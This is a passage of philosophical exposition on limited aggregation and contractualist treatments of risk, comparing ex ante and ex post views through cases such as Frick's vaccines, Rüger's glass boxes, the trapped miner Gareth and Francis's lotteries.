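Walen suggests a way to avoid the jump. As Mann describes it, a claim's weight gradually falls as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, and reaches zero at the threshold. In one simple version, a claim as strong as the strongest competing claim would count in full, and the fraction that counts would fall in a straight line to zero for a claim one tenth as strong.

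| Strength of each claim | Number needed to outweigh a death, with a sharp threshold | Number needed, with a gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 5 |
| 11 | 10 | 819 |
| 10.1 | 10 | 8,911 |
| 10 | 11 | No number is enough |

The number of weaker claims needed to outweigh a stronger one now grows without limit as the weaker claims approach the threshold, so there is no point at which a handful suddenly stops being enough. This is an improvement, but adding a death to one side can still reduce the weight of the weak claims on the other to zero, so the problems with mixed groups remain. There is also still no explanation for why the weight should reach zero at one tenth.

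Voorhoeve's test comes closest to giving the threshold a basis. If a person must accept losses of strength up to 10 to save a stranger's life, but no more, then the threshold for competing with a death is one tenth. This isn't arbitrary, because it depends on how much people may favour themselves, but people disagree about how much that is. Someone who thinks we may keep a finger rather than save a stranger must also accept that enough lost fingers outweigh a life. Someone stricter might say that we must give up even a hand, so losing a hand doesn't count against a death.

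We also have no reason to expect the same fraction for harms of every size. Perhaps you must accept a loss a tenth as bad as death to save a stranger's life, but needn't put up with a headache to spare him one ten times as painful. If the fraction were always a tenth, five steps would be enough to get from a death to a headache, with each harm relevant to the one before. This is why limited aggregationists have to deal with the spectrum argument and with choices that run in a circle.

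It is also unclear why a permission to favour yourself should affect which claims a bystander counts. You may save your own legs rather than a stranger's life because the legs are yours, but, as Parfit pointed out against Taurek, a bystander can't appeal to that permission. Voorhoeve says only that your claim is strong enough for her to consider, not that she may save your legs rather than the stranger's life. He still has to explain why your reasons for favouring yourself should determine whether she counts your claim. Van Gils discusses a related charge by Schönherr that the test begs the question.

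Other limited aggregationists also doubt the test. According to Hart, Kamm rejects the idea that relevance depends on what the person with the weaker claim may prefer, and puts more emphasis on the person with the stronger claim. Tadros thinks relevance is morally basic, so we can't derive it from what people may do for themselves. If he is right, we can recognise that headaches don't count against a life, but we shouldn't expect to find a formula for identifying other claims that don't count.

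There is therefore a reasonable basis for having a threshold, but not for any particular number. Many useful distinctions have vague boundaries, and a headache is clearly too weak to count against a death even if we can't say exactly where the threshold lies. But the uncertainty extends to serious harms. Voorhoeve thinks that enough cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, whereas Tomlin reports that Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to help people facing paraplegia while someone else dies, but not disrespectful to help people facing quadriplegia. These two leading defenders of the view would therefore give opposite advice to a hospital that could either prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia or save one life.

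## Risk judged by each person's prospects or by who is harmed

In most choices that affect many people, we know that some will suffer but not which ones. We can then measure a person's claim in two ways. On the *ex ante* view, we judge it by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so we discount a harm by how unlikely it is to happen to her. On the *ex post* view, we judge it by what people will actually have suffered, so if someone will die, that person's claim has the full weight of a death, even if we don't yet know who it will be.

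Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, separates the two views with a case about a million young children who will all die of a virus if we do nothing. We can produce only one vaccine:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying because the vaccine does nothing. The children's risks are independent.
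- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but can't work for the other 1,000 because of their genes, and we know who they are.

With Vaccine 2, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, the same as with Vaccine 3. The actual number would almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The chance that no child dies is 0.999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>434</sup>.

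Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with one paralysed leg and 0 to death. A child who dies after getting Vaccine 2 could have lived with one paralysed leg, so she loses 8. A child whose leg is paralysed after Vaccine 1 loses at most 2. If we compare the strongest single claims ex post, the loss of 8 is greater, so we must choose Vaccine 1.

Ex ante, each child's prospects are worth 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 (0.999 × 10) with Vaccine 2. Vaccine 2 therefore gives every child better prospects, and would do so even if a paralysed leg were a much smaller loss.

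| Vaccine | Expected deaths | Each child's prospects | Ex ante ranking | Ex post ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | Second | First |
| 2 | 1,000 | 9.99 | First | Tied for last |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 | Last | Tied for last |

People who add up claims can choose Vaccine 2 without judging by prospects. If each death counts for 8 and each paralysed leg for 2, a thousand deaths total 8,000, while about 999,000 paralysed legs total nearly two million. A limited aggregationist can accept this sum if a paralysed leg is serious enough to count beside a death. So the ex post view leads to Vaccine 1 only if we also compare claims one against one, as Scanlon did in 1998. But many risky activities bring each person a benefit far smaller than a working leg, and in those cases limited aggregationists too must decide how to treat risk.

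### Why the victim's name might not matter

Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) with a case that Suikkanen reproduces in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. One of them is certain to hit it. Only you can find and remove it, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out in the bad weather. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your pneumonia.

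Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of hitting the mine, so ex ante his claim is only a tenth as strong as yours. If we compare claims one by one, you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks you should go out. We know that someone will be badly hurt, and she argues that not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount his injury.

Scanlon, too, originally judged principles from the standpoint of the people they would injure. Rüger supports this approach by changing Vaccine 3. Suppose we have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 whom the vaccine can't help, but then a computer failure destroys the record of which children they are. As far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9 percent chance of survival, just as with Vaccine 2. The ex ante view therefore allows a vaccine that it would forbid if we still had the names, although the same children would die for the same reason either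 way.

Suppose a second vaccine is just like this one, except that it fails for a different thousand children. We pick one of the two at random, and then someone restores the records, so we learn the names of the children our vaccine will fail. Rüger thinks this gives us no reason to switch, because we would only be running a second lottery, which other children would lose.

Frick accepts that ignorance can affect what we may do. In a similar case, a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks we may use the vaccine without testing, because we can tell each child that it was very likely to help her, given what we could reasonably be expected to find out.

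Rüger's best case against this reply involves a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you decide where he shoots. He can fire at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, where thicker glass will stop the bullets but flying splinters will permanently disfigure the hostages, leaving each at 9.5. When you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the last box, contractualists of both kinds say you should save her.

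If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the last box. Her prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain fires at that box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let the person in the last box die.

With these figures, the answer changes once there are more than twenty-one hostages. Adding another hostage doesn't increase anyone's possible loss, so whether someone dies depends on the number of people. Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating, but Rüger thinks it is exactly the kind of aggregation that contractualists set out to avoid. The hostages would all ask you to let the villain shoot the last box, which is a better defence than anyone could offer Jones, but they would ask only because they don't know where they are.

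### Aeroplanes, vaccines and the size of the group

The ex post view has a serious problem of its own. Elizabeth Ashford pointed out in *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003) that many ordinary activities carry a remote risk of severe harm to people who gain nothing from them. For instance, parts occasionally fall off aircraft, and if enough planes fly, debris will almost certainly hit someone on the ground. That person will lose much more than a traveller who has to take the train instead, so the ex post view seems to prohibit flying.

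Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the problem extends to almost everything people do. If each person could look ahead and see how a principle would turn out for her, someone could veto virtually any useful activity. She borrows John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for the result. (Norcross used the deaths that follow from faster speed limits to argue that we already add up small benefits.)

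In 1998, Scanlon tried to avoid this conclusion by requiring only that we take reasonable precautions. We may build transmission towers to improve television reception, even though the work may hurt some of the builders as badly as the fallen equipment hurts Jones. If we take adequate care and a builder is still hurt, we have merely failed to prevent an accident, whereas in Jones's case we would be refusing to help someone who needs it.

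Fried doubts that the difference between risking harm and causing certain harm can matter this much. If a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and we give it to ten million people, we can describe the same programme as imposing a tiny risk on each person or as causing ten expected deaths. She also points out that no harm is completely certain in advance, since even a gun held to someone's head can misfire.

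The size of the group also poses a problem for ex post contractualism. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical into the groundwater. The chemical gives each of the forty million residents a one-in-forty-million chance of death. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 people, the chance that anyone dies is just over 1 percent. An ex post contractualist who discounts for this low probability might let each county release the chemical but forbid the state government to do so, even though every resident would face the same risk either way.

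The same thing happens with Vaccine 2. In a clinic with 250 children, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least one will die. A loss of 8 discounted by that chance is less than 1.8, which is not enough to outweigh the loss of 2 from a paralysed leg. With 288 children, the discounted loss is just over 2. So four thousand clinics could each use Vaccine 2 on 250 children, but a health ministry could not use it on the same million. It is hard to believe that the parents' objections should depend on whether the clinics or the ministry makes the decision.

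### One child at a time

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view starts with a single child. If we were treating only her, we would surely give her Vaccine 2, because her prospects are much better with it and nobody else's interests are at stake. As with Dougherty's poisoned patients, the risks are independent, so we have the same reason to give Vaccine 2 to each of the million children.

If a child died, we could tell her parents that we had done what was best for her, given everything anyone knew at the time. We couldn't say that to anyone if we had chosen Vaccine 1. Rüger calls the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

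Frick also thinks that the ex post view treats the individual child oddly. If she alone faces a gamble that is clearly in her interest and dies, she has no complaint. But if she is one of a million children who face it, then on this view she has a strong complaint, because some child was almost certain to die. Frick objects that this strengthens her claim by appealing to what would have happened to other children if she had lived, which he thinks amounts to aggregating across possible outcomes.

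Rüger answers that this differs from adding up headaches. When more people run a risk of death, someone is more likely to die, and that person will suffer the whole loss, whereas nobody suffers the sum of the headaches. He is right about the loss, but this doesn't explain why what we owe one child should depend on how many others we vaccinate.

Other contractualists have reached the ex ante view from everyday cases. Aaron James notes that we let ambulances break traffic rules even though they sometimes hit people. Each of us accepts a slightly higher risk of being hit because we have a good chance of one day needing to reach a hospital quickly. We don't need to add up the lives saved to justify this. Rahul Kumar argues that we should be able to justify a principle to each person from her own point of view, without pretending that she knows less than she does. Scanlon has since moved to the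 ex ante view and, Rüger reports, credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

Fried thinks the change helps contractualists little. When a million children have identical prospects, the expected total is a million times what each can expect, so whatever is best for each child also gives the largest total. So contractualists who choose Vaccine 2 because it is best for each child agree with full aggregationists. But the two can disagree when some people bear the risks and others get the benefits, or when we already know who will lose.

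### Choosing victims by lottery

Scanlon's original reason for rejecting the ex ante view was that it seems to allow terrible rules. Suppose scientists could develop a perfect vaccine by killing a hundred of the million children, chosen at random, in experiments. Each child's risk of death would be one in ten thousand, a tenth of the risk with Vaccine 2, and her prospects would be worth 9.999. If we judged the whole plan by each child's prospects, we would have to prefer it.

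Frick answers with a *decomposition test*. If a plan has several voluntary steps, we must be able to justify each step to everyone when we take it. The draw might pass, but once it has picked a child, the scientists can't justify killing her, since she is then certain to die and can no longer expect to benefit. The plan therefore fails. Vaccine 2 passes because we never have to do anything to a child after learning that it will kill her.

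Kamm draws a similar line with two ambulance cases. A town may let its ambulance speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. But the town may not arrange in advance for the driver to be unable to brake for a pedestrian when stopping would mean that five patients die. By the time the pedestrian is in front of the ambulance, the risk is no longer in her interest. Fried objects that she is the same person before and after she learns of her bad luck. We need a reason to listen to her later objection and ignore her earlier agreement, and the requirement to consider individuals one by one doesn't supply it.

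Anatol Rapoport told a story, which he could not vouch for, that illustrates a drawback of the test. At an Allied air base in the Pacific during the Second World War, pilots had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would not have to fly. Before the draw, each pilot's chance of survival would have been twice as high, and out of a hundred pilots, fifty would have died instead of seventy-five. The base rejected the plan.

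The test supports that decision because, after the draw, the commanders would be sending identified men to certain death. Steuwer thinks the decision was right, but others may find it hard to see why twenty-five more men should die.

Steuwer also changes the story so that neither the commanders nor the pilots know which planes carry the bombs. The pilots with empty planes find out only at the target and then fly on to safety. At take-off, each pilot has a 50 percent chance of survival as far as anyone can tell, so an ex ante contractualist may have to permit the mission. Steuwer thinks the revised plan is just as objectionable as the original. If he is right, the decomposition test gives the wrong answer whenever we can arrange not to know whom we are killing.

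### The trapped miner

The ex ante view also favours *identified* victims, people we know in advance will suffer, over *statistical* victims, of whom we know only the expected number. In an example from Frick that Suikkanen discusses, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for a hundred other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, which should save two lives.

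Gareth faces near-certain death, while each of the other miners would avoid a 2 percent risk of it. Comparing their claims one by one favors Gareth. A limited aggregationist could get the same result by first discounting each claim by its probability. On the earlier scale, with a death at 100 and the threshold at 10, each of the other miners has a claim of 2, which is too small to count against Gareth's.

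Frick thinks we should rescue Gareth, and that the ex post view wrongly implies we should save the two miners instead. Rüger replies that if we rescue Gareth, the chance that the extra risk kills at least two miners is only about 60 percent. An ex post contractualist can take this into account, so she needn't treat two expected deaths as if they were certain.

But the ex ante view gives the same answer however many miners there are, because each miner's own risk is still far less serious than Gareth's death. With a thousand others, rescuing Gareth would mean losing twenty lives in expectation, and with a million it would mean losing 20,000.

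Frick accepts that this goes too far. He responds by treating justifiability to each person as only one part of morality. We may owe it to Gareth to rescue him, but other people's well-being also matters, so we should let him die if rescuing him would lead to a much greater loss of life.

This seems sensible, but Frick then needs a theory of aggregation for the other part of morality. Suppose the money could buy a lifetime's supply of aspirin for a million miners who get headaches from the stuffy air. If everyone's well-being adds up, enough headaches could outweigh Gareth's life, and contractualism would protect him only from small groups. If headaches don't count but deaths do, Frick needs something like limited aggregation. He must also explain why a 2 percent risk of death counts there when it was too weak to count against Gareth under contractualism.

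Rüger also objects that ex post contractualists could make the same move and choose Vaccine 2 on the grounds that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss overall. Rüger adds that the move doesn't help with the glass boxes. Disfiguring twenty-five people is a loss of 12.5 in total and killing one is a loss of 10, so considering everyone's well-being would only strengthen the case for shooting the hostage.

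### What we owe someone who has been hit

Kumar thinks people living under flight paths could accept air travel if airlines took proper care and compensated anyone they injured. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the compensation should go to the injured.

Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm when debris from a plane hits him. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. Endörfer assumes that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. We could promise that sum to anyone who is hit, or we could pay everyone at risk fifty cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Since we expect ten injuries, either scheme should cost about $5 million.

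Each person can expect to get fifty cents under either scheme. If people care only about the average payout, they have no reason to object to the advance payment, and they would prefer the advance payment if we raised it to a dollar. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he has already had his dollar.

Ex ante contractualists can reply that most people would rather be insured, because half a million dollars does far more for someone who has just lost an arm than fifty cents does for someone in good health. Endörfer answers that people would accept cash if we offered enough, perhaps $10,000 each, which would cost $100 billion. He says each contributor's share might still be small, and contractualists can't add the shares together. But even split among a hundred million passengers, the cost would be $1,000 each, and any of them could object to paying that when a few cents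 from each would insure everyone.

The decomposition test also seems to require us to ask what we owe Jeb after the accident, when he is certain to have lost an arm and we could each help him at little burden to ourselves. Endörfer poses a dilemma for a similar appeal to a duty of aid. If we only have to get Jeb to a hospital, we are still being callous. If we have to make up for his whole loss, ex post contractualists can allow air travel too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

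The second half of the dilemma shows only that the ex ante view's rival is less restrictive than critics supposed, not that the ex ante view is wrong about Jeb. If Jeb will be fully compensated, he no longer has a stronger claim than people who would have to give up flying. Endörfer adds that compensation doesn't make every act permissible. It would still be wrong to fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at someone's legs, even if we paid for the injury.

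Nobody can compensate the dead, though. Endörfer thinks we may let ambulances speed even if they kill one person for every two they save, because the losses on both sides are comparable. He accepts that we should perhaps stop routing planes over houses and setting speed limits that are almost certain to kill someone, where the benefits are much smaller than a life. Vaccine 2 remains a problem for this view too, unless its defenders add the million paralysed legs together.

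### Chance and ignorance

Steuwer agrees with ex ante contractualists that we should discount risks, but only when the outcome is still open. If something already settles who will die, he thinks that person has the full claim of someone facing death, even if we can't find out who it is.

He develops the view through a series of cases from Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. One will cause Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, to lose a leg. The other will kill exactly one of forty million Californians.

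In the first version, the government releases a dust cloud that kills the only Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, so on the usual ex ante view each Californian has a one-in-forty-million risk of death, and the government should protect Bob's leg. Steuwer thinks this is a mistake because "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" picks out one person, who is certain to die if the government releases the dust and therefore has a stronger claim than Bob.

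In the second version, a giant roulette wheel in the sky drops a ball on one Californian, and nothing settles in advance where it will land. Otsuka thinks the government should still sacrifice Bob's leg. Steuwer disagrees, because before the wheel spins there is no particular person who is going to die. Bob could ask who has the stronger claim, and nobody could answer. If the government takes his leg instead, the wheel never spins, so there will never be an answer. (Later cases, in which perhaps nobody dies, raise further difficulties.)

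On this view, we may use Vaccine 2 if it fails through some random process in the body, but not if it fails because of a gene that certain children already have, even if we can't test for the gene. Steuwer would therefore agree with Rüger about the lost records and the opaque glass boxes.

His reason is that if a child loses in a truly random draw, we can tell her parents that she had a very good chance of surviving. If her genes had already determined that she would die, she never had a chance, even though we thought she did. He also thinks we should ignore what people would agree to only because they lack information. If you were responsible for all million children and knew that the vaccine couldn't help a thousand of them, you would know that choosing it was against the interests of some of the children.

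This handles the glass boxes well, but it makes a lot depend on how a harm comes about. Two vaccines could each kill a thousand children, with the same risk to each child as far as any doctor could tell, and we might be allowed to use only one of them. Steuwer accepts this, but it is harder to accept when the benefit is smaller, as with a vaccine for a disease that is unpleasant but not fatal. If a few people have an unknown allergy that makes the vaccine lethal, Steuwer's view seems to let their claims rule it out, though most of us think doctors may use such vaccines when the risk is low enough.

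Frick doesn't rely on objective chance, and Rüger doubts that it exists. If physical laws fix everything in advance, the roulette ball's victim is as doomed as the Californian with the gene. Steuwer replies that the outcome only needs to be open at the level where people make decisions. The exact force of a coin toss may determine how the coin lands, but nobody can choose to toss it with exactly that force. In this sense, most road deaths are a matter of chance too. The reply is reasonable, but we still have to decide how much detail to include when we describe a choice.

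Steuwer's view can favour statistical victims. Suppose you can go north and save one person, or go south and save one of two others, chosen at random. Going south would give each of those two a half chance of survival. Steuwer thinks their claims are strong enough to be added together and weighed against the northerner's, and that the southerners can also complain about how unequal the chances would be if you went north. So on this view you should go south, although one person survives either way.

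Steuwer still has trouble with very small risks. If the roulette wheel dropped ten balls, each Californian would have a one-in-four-million chance of death, and he would let it spin to save Bob's leg. He points out that any Californian would have to call an ambulance for Bob even if calling carried that risk. But he allows that at some number of expected deaths we should let Bob lose his leg, so, like Frick, he needs to know when numbers override an individual's claim.

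### Counting the harm and the exposure

Suikkanen follows the ex post view in not discounting harms by their probability, but also lets people object to living under a risk. If Jones points a revolver loaded with one bullet at Smith and pulls the trigger, Smith can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, he can complain about both being shot and the risk. Because both complaints belong to the same person, contractualists can add them together.

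With Vaccine 1, a child was certain to end up with a paralysed leg. With Vaccine 2, a child who dies suffers a greater harm but faced only a one-in-a-thousand chance of it. If the chance each child faced counts for enough, the objection to Vaccine 1 is stronger, and even someone who judges risk by who is harmed can choose Vaccine 2.

Suikkanen doesn't say how much exposure should count, but Rüger's scale gives a rough idea. Let exposure to a risk count for *w* times the expected loss. The objection to Vaccine 1 is then 2 + 2*w*, and the objection to Vaccine 2 is 8 + 0.008*w*. The first is larger only if *w* is more than about three. Being certain to lose the use of a leg would then have to be more than three times as bad as losing it. That seems far too much, especially since both of the child's complaints would be about the same leg.

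Suikkanen sees it as an advantage that different weights can match whatever we think about cases like these. But if we choose the weight to get the answer we already wanted, we can't use it to check whether that answer is right. His view also has a strange result for a child who dies after getting Vaccine 2. He acknowledges that she must have a stronger objection to Vaccine 1, which would have saved her life, than to Vaccine 2, which didn't.

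Suikkanen explains Gareth's case better. People in a community assure each other that they will help in an emergency, so Gareth could complain both that he was dying and that others had abandoned him. He thinks this is enough to justify the rescue when two other lives are at stake. But if we always rescued the trapped miner, even when 20,000 others would die as a result, everyone would face a serious risk of dying in a preventable accident. Any of those 20,000 could object to that risk as well as to her death. This gives a contractualist a reason to stop rescuing at some point without appealing to total well-being, although the argument still depends on how much weight the risk deserves.

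## Small chances of a large loss for very many people

A loss can count as small because it is slight, like missing part of a football match, or because it is unlikely, like a one-in-a-million chance of death. Unlikely losses are harder for limited aggregationists to deal with, because a person who does suffer one may lose everything. It also matters whether the danger would strike people separately or all at once.

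### Separate risks and shared risks

The forum post *Summary* retells a case in which we have five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and will die unless he gets all five. Five healthy people each need one dose for protection from the same illness, and we know that exactly one of them will otherwise catch it and die. Ex ante, each of the five faces a one-in-five chance of death, so Bernard has the strongest claim. Ex post, one person dies whatever we do, so the strongest claims on each side are equal.

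The same expected number of deaths can result from separate risks or a shared one. The five might each have a one-in-five chance of falling ill, whatever happens to the others. Or there might be a one-in-five chance that all of them fall ill and a four-in-five chance that none does.

| | Exactly one falls ill | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each named person's chance of death | 20% | 20% | 20% |
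| Chance that at least one dies | 100% | 67% | 20% |
| Chance that at least two die | 0% | 26% | 20% |
| Chance that all five die | 0% | 0.03% | 20% |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When nobody knows how many people will die, ex post contractualists need a way to assign claims. Steuwer suggests that they rank people in each possible outcome by how much they lose. "The worst-off person" then means whoever ranks first in each outcome, and we discount her claim by the chance that she escapes harm. Her chance of dying is the chance that at least one person dies, the second-ranked person's is the chance that at least two die, and so on.

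If the risks are separate, whoever ends up worst off has a 67 percent chance of death, far higher than any named person's. If the risk is shared, the person at each place in the ranking has a 20 percent chance, the same as each named person. In that case the two views start from the same claims, and both favour Bernard.

The difference between independent and shared risks grows with the population. In one of Steuwer's cases, forty million Californians each have a gun pointed at them with a one-in-forty-million chance of firing. If the guns fire independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies. If a single random device fired all the guns or none, that chance would be one in forty million.

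A commenter on *Summary* asked why a harm that never happens should give anyone an ex post complaint. The reply was that we have to decide before we know the outcome. And if we didn't discount possible harms, we couldn't cure a horrid migraine at a one-in-a-hundred-billion risk of killing a bystander.

However, discounting has the drawback that it can violate Steuwer's principle of *equal treatment for equal statistical loss*. On this principle, we should treat two cases alike if they have the same expected loss and differ only in how the possible losses are spread across outcomes. The three versions of Bernard's case differ only in this way, but an ex post theorist who discounts claims and compares the strongest ones will treat them differently.

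### The Texans and the New Yorkers

Francis tests limited aggregation with a much smaller shared risk. A hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that something will kill eight million New Yorkers. We know everyone in both groups by name and can remove only one of the dangers. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 lives in expectation, while protecting the Texans saves 100.

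On the earlier scale, a death had a strength of 100, and a claim needed a strength of at least 10 to count against it. Each New Yorker's claim has a strength of 0.01 ex ante. The worst-off New Yorker's claim has the same strength ex post, because nobody in the city dies unless everybody does. On both views, the New Yorkers' claims are too weak to count, so we save the Texans. If the New Yorkers' claims did count, they would add up to 80,000 against the Texans' 10,000.

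Francis thinks both views are mistaken. Against the ex ante view, he supposes that a lottery will kill exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers unless we stop it, but that we could instead save Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker again has a claim of only 0.01, so on the ex ante view we would have to save Ted and let 800 people die.

He then imagines a quintillion people in Andromeda, a trillion of whom will die in a similar lottery. Each person's one-in-a-million risk of death presumably wouldn't count against the certain loss of Ted's left hand. Frick's appeal to everyone's well-being already needed something like limited aggregation, and Francis adds that if such a theory can handle these cases, we no longer need the ex ante view.

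He argues against the ex post view using three lotteries. Each has a hundred million tickets, and whoever holds the ticket drawn will die. In each case, we can either cancel the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger.

In the first lottery, 99 million people hold one ticket each. In the second, Ted holds all 99 million tickets. Each lottery has a 99 percent chance of killing someone, so an ex post theorist treats them alike. We surely shouldn't let Ted die to prevent broken fingers, so the theorist must disregard the broken fingers in the first lottery too.

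In the third lottery, only Bill has a ticket, and his risk is one in a hundred million. We may prevent the broken fingers, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians. So the fingers count when Bill is the only entrant but not when 99 million people enter, even though no entrant faces a greater risk than he did.

Francis says this ignores the separateness of persons. On his principle, the strength and relevance of a person's claim can't depend on how many equally strong claims accompany or oppose it. The principle is weaker than Scanlon's individualist restriction, because it lets us add claims up once we have decided they count. It also explains why a headache doesn't start to count against a death just because a billion other people have headaches.

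An ex post theorist might answer that a real person will almost certainly die in the first lottery and that this person has a strong claim, whoever it is. Francis supposes that person is Bill. If he also has a strong claim when he enters alone, we can't tell whether to save him until after the draw. If he has one only when other people enter too, his claim depends on theirs. None of the 99 million entrants faces more than a one-in-a-hundred-million risk.

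This is a good argument against giving one of the entrants a strong claim before the draw. But an ex post theorist can reject Francis's principle and still distinguish deaths from headaches, using Rüger's point that a larger lottery makes it more likely that someone will die. Francis accepts that rejecting his principle is consistent, but challenges ex post theorists to justify limiting aggregation in another way, and Rüger's point seems a promising place to start.

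He uses the same principle to defend the New Yorkers. He thinks that if we should save 800 random New Yorkers rather than Ted, their claims must be relevant to Ted's. By the principle, each claim would still be relevant if only one New Yorker were in the lottery. It would also be relevant if we tied the risks together so that either everyone or nobody died. The risks are tied together this way in the original case, so the New Yorkers' claims are relevant there too. Someone who thinks it matters whether anybody is likely to die can reject the step that ties the risks together.

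### Large enough to count, too unlikely to exclude others

In Voorhoeve's theory, the strength of a claim determines how much it adds to the total, whether it counts against stronger claims, and whether it stops weaker ones from counting. Francis uses two measures of strength. To decide whether a claim is relevant to stronger ones, he uses the full size of the possible harm. To add claims up and to decide which other claims they exclude, he discounts the harm by its probability. He calls this the *Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance* view.

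If we give a broken finger a strength of 0.1, his view has these results:

| Choice | Do the weaker claims count? | Totals | What we should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Texans or 8 million New Yorkers | Yes, each New Yorker could lose 100 and the threshold is 10 | 10,000 to 80,000 | Protect the New Yorkers |
| Ted with 99 million tickets or 99 million fingers | No, a finger is 0.1 and the threshold is 9.9 | 99 to 0 | Save Ted |
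| 99 million people with one ticket each or 99 million fingers | Yes, a finger is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.0000001 | 99 to 9.9 million | Prevent the broken fingers |

The last result is hard to accept, because someone will almost certainly die so that others can avoid broken fingers. The view also implies that we should spare enough Texans a migraine rather than save one Californian chosen at random.

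Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment screens. One estimate attributes 3.3 million deaths in 2015 to air pollution. The screens account for between 0.003 and 0.01 percent of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year. It is far from obvious that we should stop making them. That conclusion would be much more plausible if making them leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

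That contrast gives some support to treating known victims differently, but most passengers have probably never thought about the pollution deaths. Francis's verdicts also form a circle. He holds that we should save 800 random New Yorkers rather than Ted, and save Ted rather than prevent any number of migraines, but prevent enough migraines rather than save the 800. He points out that limited aggregation leads to circles even without risk.

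Judging relevance by the worst that could happen has a further problem, because many minor harms carry some risk of death. Suppose a woman with a headache will drive to the pharmacy unless we bring her an aspirin. She could die on the way, so on this view her claim counts against a stranger's certain death, and her headache then seems to count as well. With enough people like her, headaches would outweigh a life. Francis could avoid this by counting only the part of her expected loss that comes from the risk of dying, but he would have to divide one person's claim into parts.

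Francis also needs to decide how to describe the people at risk. Imagine that we can either cure Superman, who will otherwise die, or spare everyone else in the city a harm slightly too small to count against certain death. We know only that he is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. If we go by those names, two people each face a 50 percent risk of death, but if we call him Superman, one person is certain to die. Francis answers that we should use each person's own assessment of the risk, provided everyone has the same information. This works for the New Yorkers, but it leaves Superman's case unresolved, since he knows who he is.

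### Catastrophes that will probably not happen

Curran (2025) says in *Longtermism and aggregation* that limited aggregationists should save the few in cases like this. She is interested in *longtermism*, the view that we have compelling moral reasons to improve the very distant future because so many people may live then. She cites a conservative estimate of 100 trillion future people in expectation. But we have so little control over distant events that we can usually improve each person's prospects by only a tiny amount.

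In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on the security of artificial intelligence. A hundred million people share a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve that risk. The research would save fifty lives in expectation, forty more than the treatment. Each of the hundred million has a claim of 0.00005 on the earlier scale, which is far too weak to count against the patients' claims.

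If the risks were separate, about a hundred people would die without the research and about fifty with it. Arthur could then tell the patients that treating them would have left about fifty other people to die. With a shared risk, he would have to admit that his donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether anyone else lives. Curran therefore thinks that choosing the research in that case would fail to respect the patients.

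She and Francis disagree here. He thinks a claim that is relevant when the risks are separate must remain relevant when they are shared. She denies that equal expected losses always call for equal treatment, because what we can say to the people we don't help depends on what we expect to happen.

She also applies Voorhoeve's test of whether people may avoid their own loss rather than prevent a stranger's. Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road. If he crosses to help, there is a very small chance that a car will come round the bend and kill him. Most people would agree that he must cross. If he may not avoid that tiny risk rather than save the child's life, the test suggests that tiny risks don't count against near-certain death.

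But the test gives the same answer when the risks are separate. Each New Yorker in the lottery might have to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk to save Ted, yet it seems clear that we should save the 800. Anyone who accepts this must either apply the test to the people who will actually die, whoever they are, or admit that the test isn't decisive for risks. Curran takes the first option when she allows an ex post theorist to count about fifty deaths from separate risks.

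Curran considers the proposal to judge relevance before discounting for probability. She objects that we could then never open a convenient flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because nobody's convenience would count against his possible death. This is a good objection to using the full size of a harm throughout, but it doesn't affect Francis's view, because Francis discounts the islander's claim for probability when deciding whether it excludes others. The passengers' convenience therefore still counts.

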